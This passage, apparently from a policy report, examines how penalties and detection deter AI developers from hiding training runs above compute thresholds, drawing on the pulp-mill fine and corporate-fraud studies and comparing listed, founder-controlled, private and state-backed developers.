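Cases like these can make deterrence look weaker than it is. A manager who considers hiding something and decides against it doesn't appear in court records. Thousands of companies face the same laws on emissions and exports, and most of them may comply because of the penalties. The studies of share prices have a related problem, because they cover only companies that regulators caught.

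Researchers can sometimes measure deterrence by looking at how companies behave after a regulator punishes another company. Shimshack and Ward (2005) did this for water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no measurable effect.

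The finding is encouraging for compute rules, because the mills reported their own figures to the regulator, as AI developers would. But some mills might have responded to a fine by reporting fewer violations instead of polluting less. Mills also discharge waste continuously and hear regularly from inspectors, whereas an AI developer may train only a few models a year above a compute threshold.

The number of undiscovered violations is even harder to estimate. Karpoff and colleagues compared the 585 enforcement actions with 1,455 cases in which companies had corrected their published accounts. Regulators caught about 40% of offenders if every correction reflected misconduct, or 80% if half the corrections were innocent. These estimates, which the researchers call very rough, leave out frauds that never led to a correction.

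Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whose earlier study traced who exposes frauds, later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and brought them unusual scrutiny, and compared the frauds that came out at those companies with the frauds at others.

A one-in-three chance of detection would deter the listed developer in the earlier example from breaking the European rule but not the state rules. It would not deter the private developer from breaking any of them. The actual chance of detecting a hidden training run could be higher or lower.

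Because successful deterrence is invisible, the Volkswagen and Cadence cases can't be used to estimate how often deterrence fails. But that doesn't show that audits and boards prevent many violations, and both companies had them. The mills responded to fines from a regulator that already had their figures and used its powers. A similar effect on AI developers would probably depend on the European Commission and the states having the developers' figures and using their own powers.

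### Which companies have the most to lose?

The terms in the model differ a great deal from one type of developer to another.

| Type of developer | Main costs if caught | What weakens deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US company without a controlling shareholder | European fines, investor suits, dismissal of executives | A large budget makes one run hard to see |
| Founder-controlled listed company | European fines, investor suits, a fall in the founder's own wealth | Other shareholders can't easily remove the founder |
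| Private laboratory | European fines, trouble raising money | Few investors, who may profit from the run |
| State-backed or foreign developer | Loss of access to European or American markets | Its government may support it, and foreign courts may not reach its managers |

Widely held companies such as Microsoft and Amazon face the widest range of these risks. Their shareholders can sue, their directors can dismiss the chief executive, and short sellers can profit from exposing them. They also have large businesses besides AI that a scandal could damage. The extra profit from one hidden model would rarely justify these risks for the company, but a manager whose bonus depends on the model might decide they are worth taking, as Cadence's sales staff apparently did.

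A founder who controls a listed company has a lot of personal wealth at stake. If the company's value fell by $8 billion, a founder with 15% of the shares would lose $1.2 billion, far more than any likely personal fine. But the founder would also get 15% of any gain, and has less reason to fear dismissal. Family control did not stop Volkswagen from cheating, although there is no way to tell whether a company with scattered shareholders would have behaved better.

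The deterrent effect on private laboratories is harder to judge. Their shares are difficult to sell short, and they have few shareholders who might sue, but European fines still apply to them in full. A laboratory that constantly needs new money also depends on its reputation with investors, who might stop funding it if they learned of a hidden training run, or might be pleased with the model. Its exposure to these risks grows as it prepares to list its shares.

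Deterrence varies most among state-backed and foreign developers. The European law applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its offices, so a Chinese developer with many European customers has something to lose, while one that sells only at home has very little. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because a government can't easily reach insiders at a foreign state's project. He rates a register of chips as moderately effective against states.

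The Cadence case shows how limited the reach of American law can be. Prosecutors blamed the American parent for the actions of employees at its Chinese subsidiary, without alleging that anyone at the parent had knowingly broken the law. Duffy and colleagues consider this legally aggressive and suggest that prosecutors may have recognised that a Chinese company was unlikely to plead guilty in an American court. Prosecutors would have nobody similar to pursue if a foreign developer had no American parent, investors or customers.
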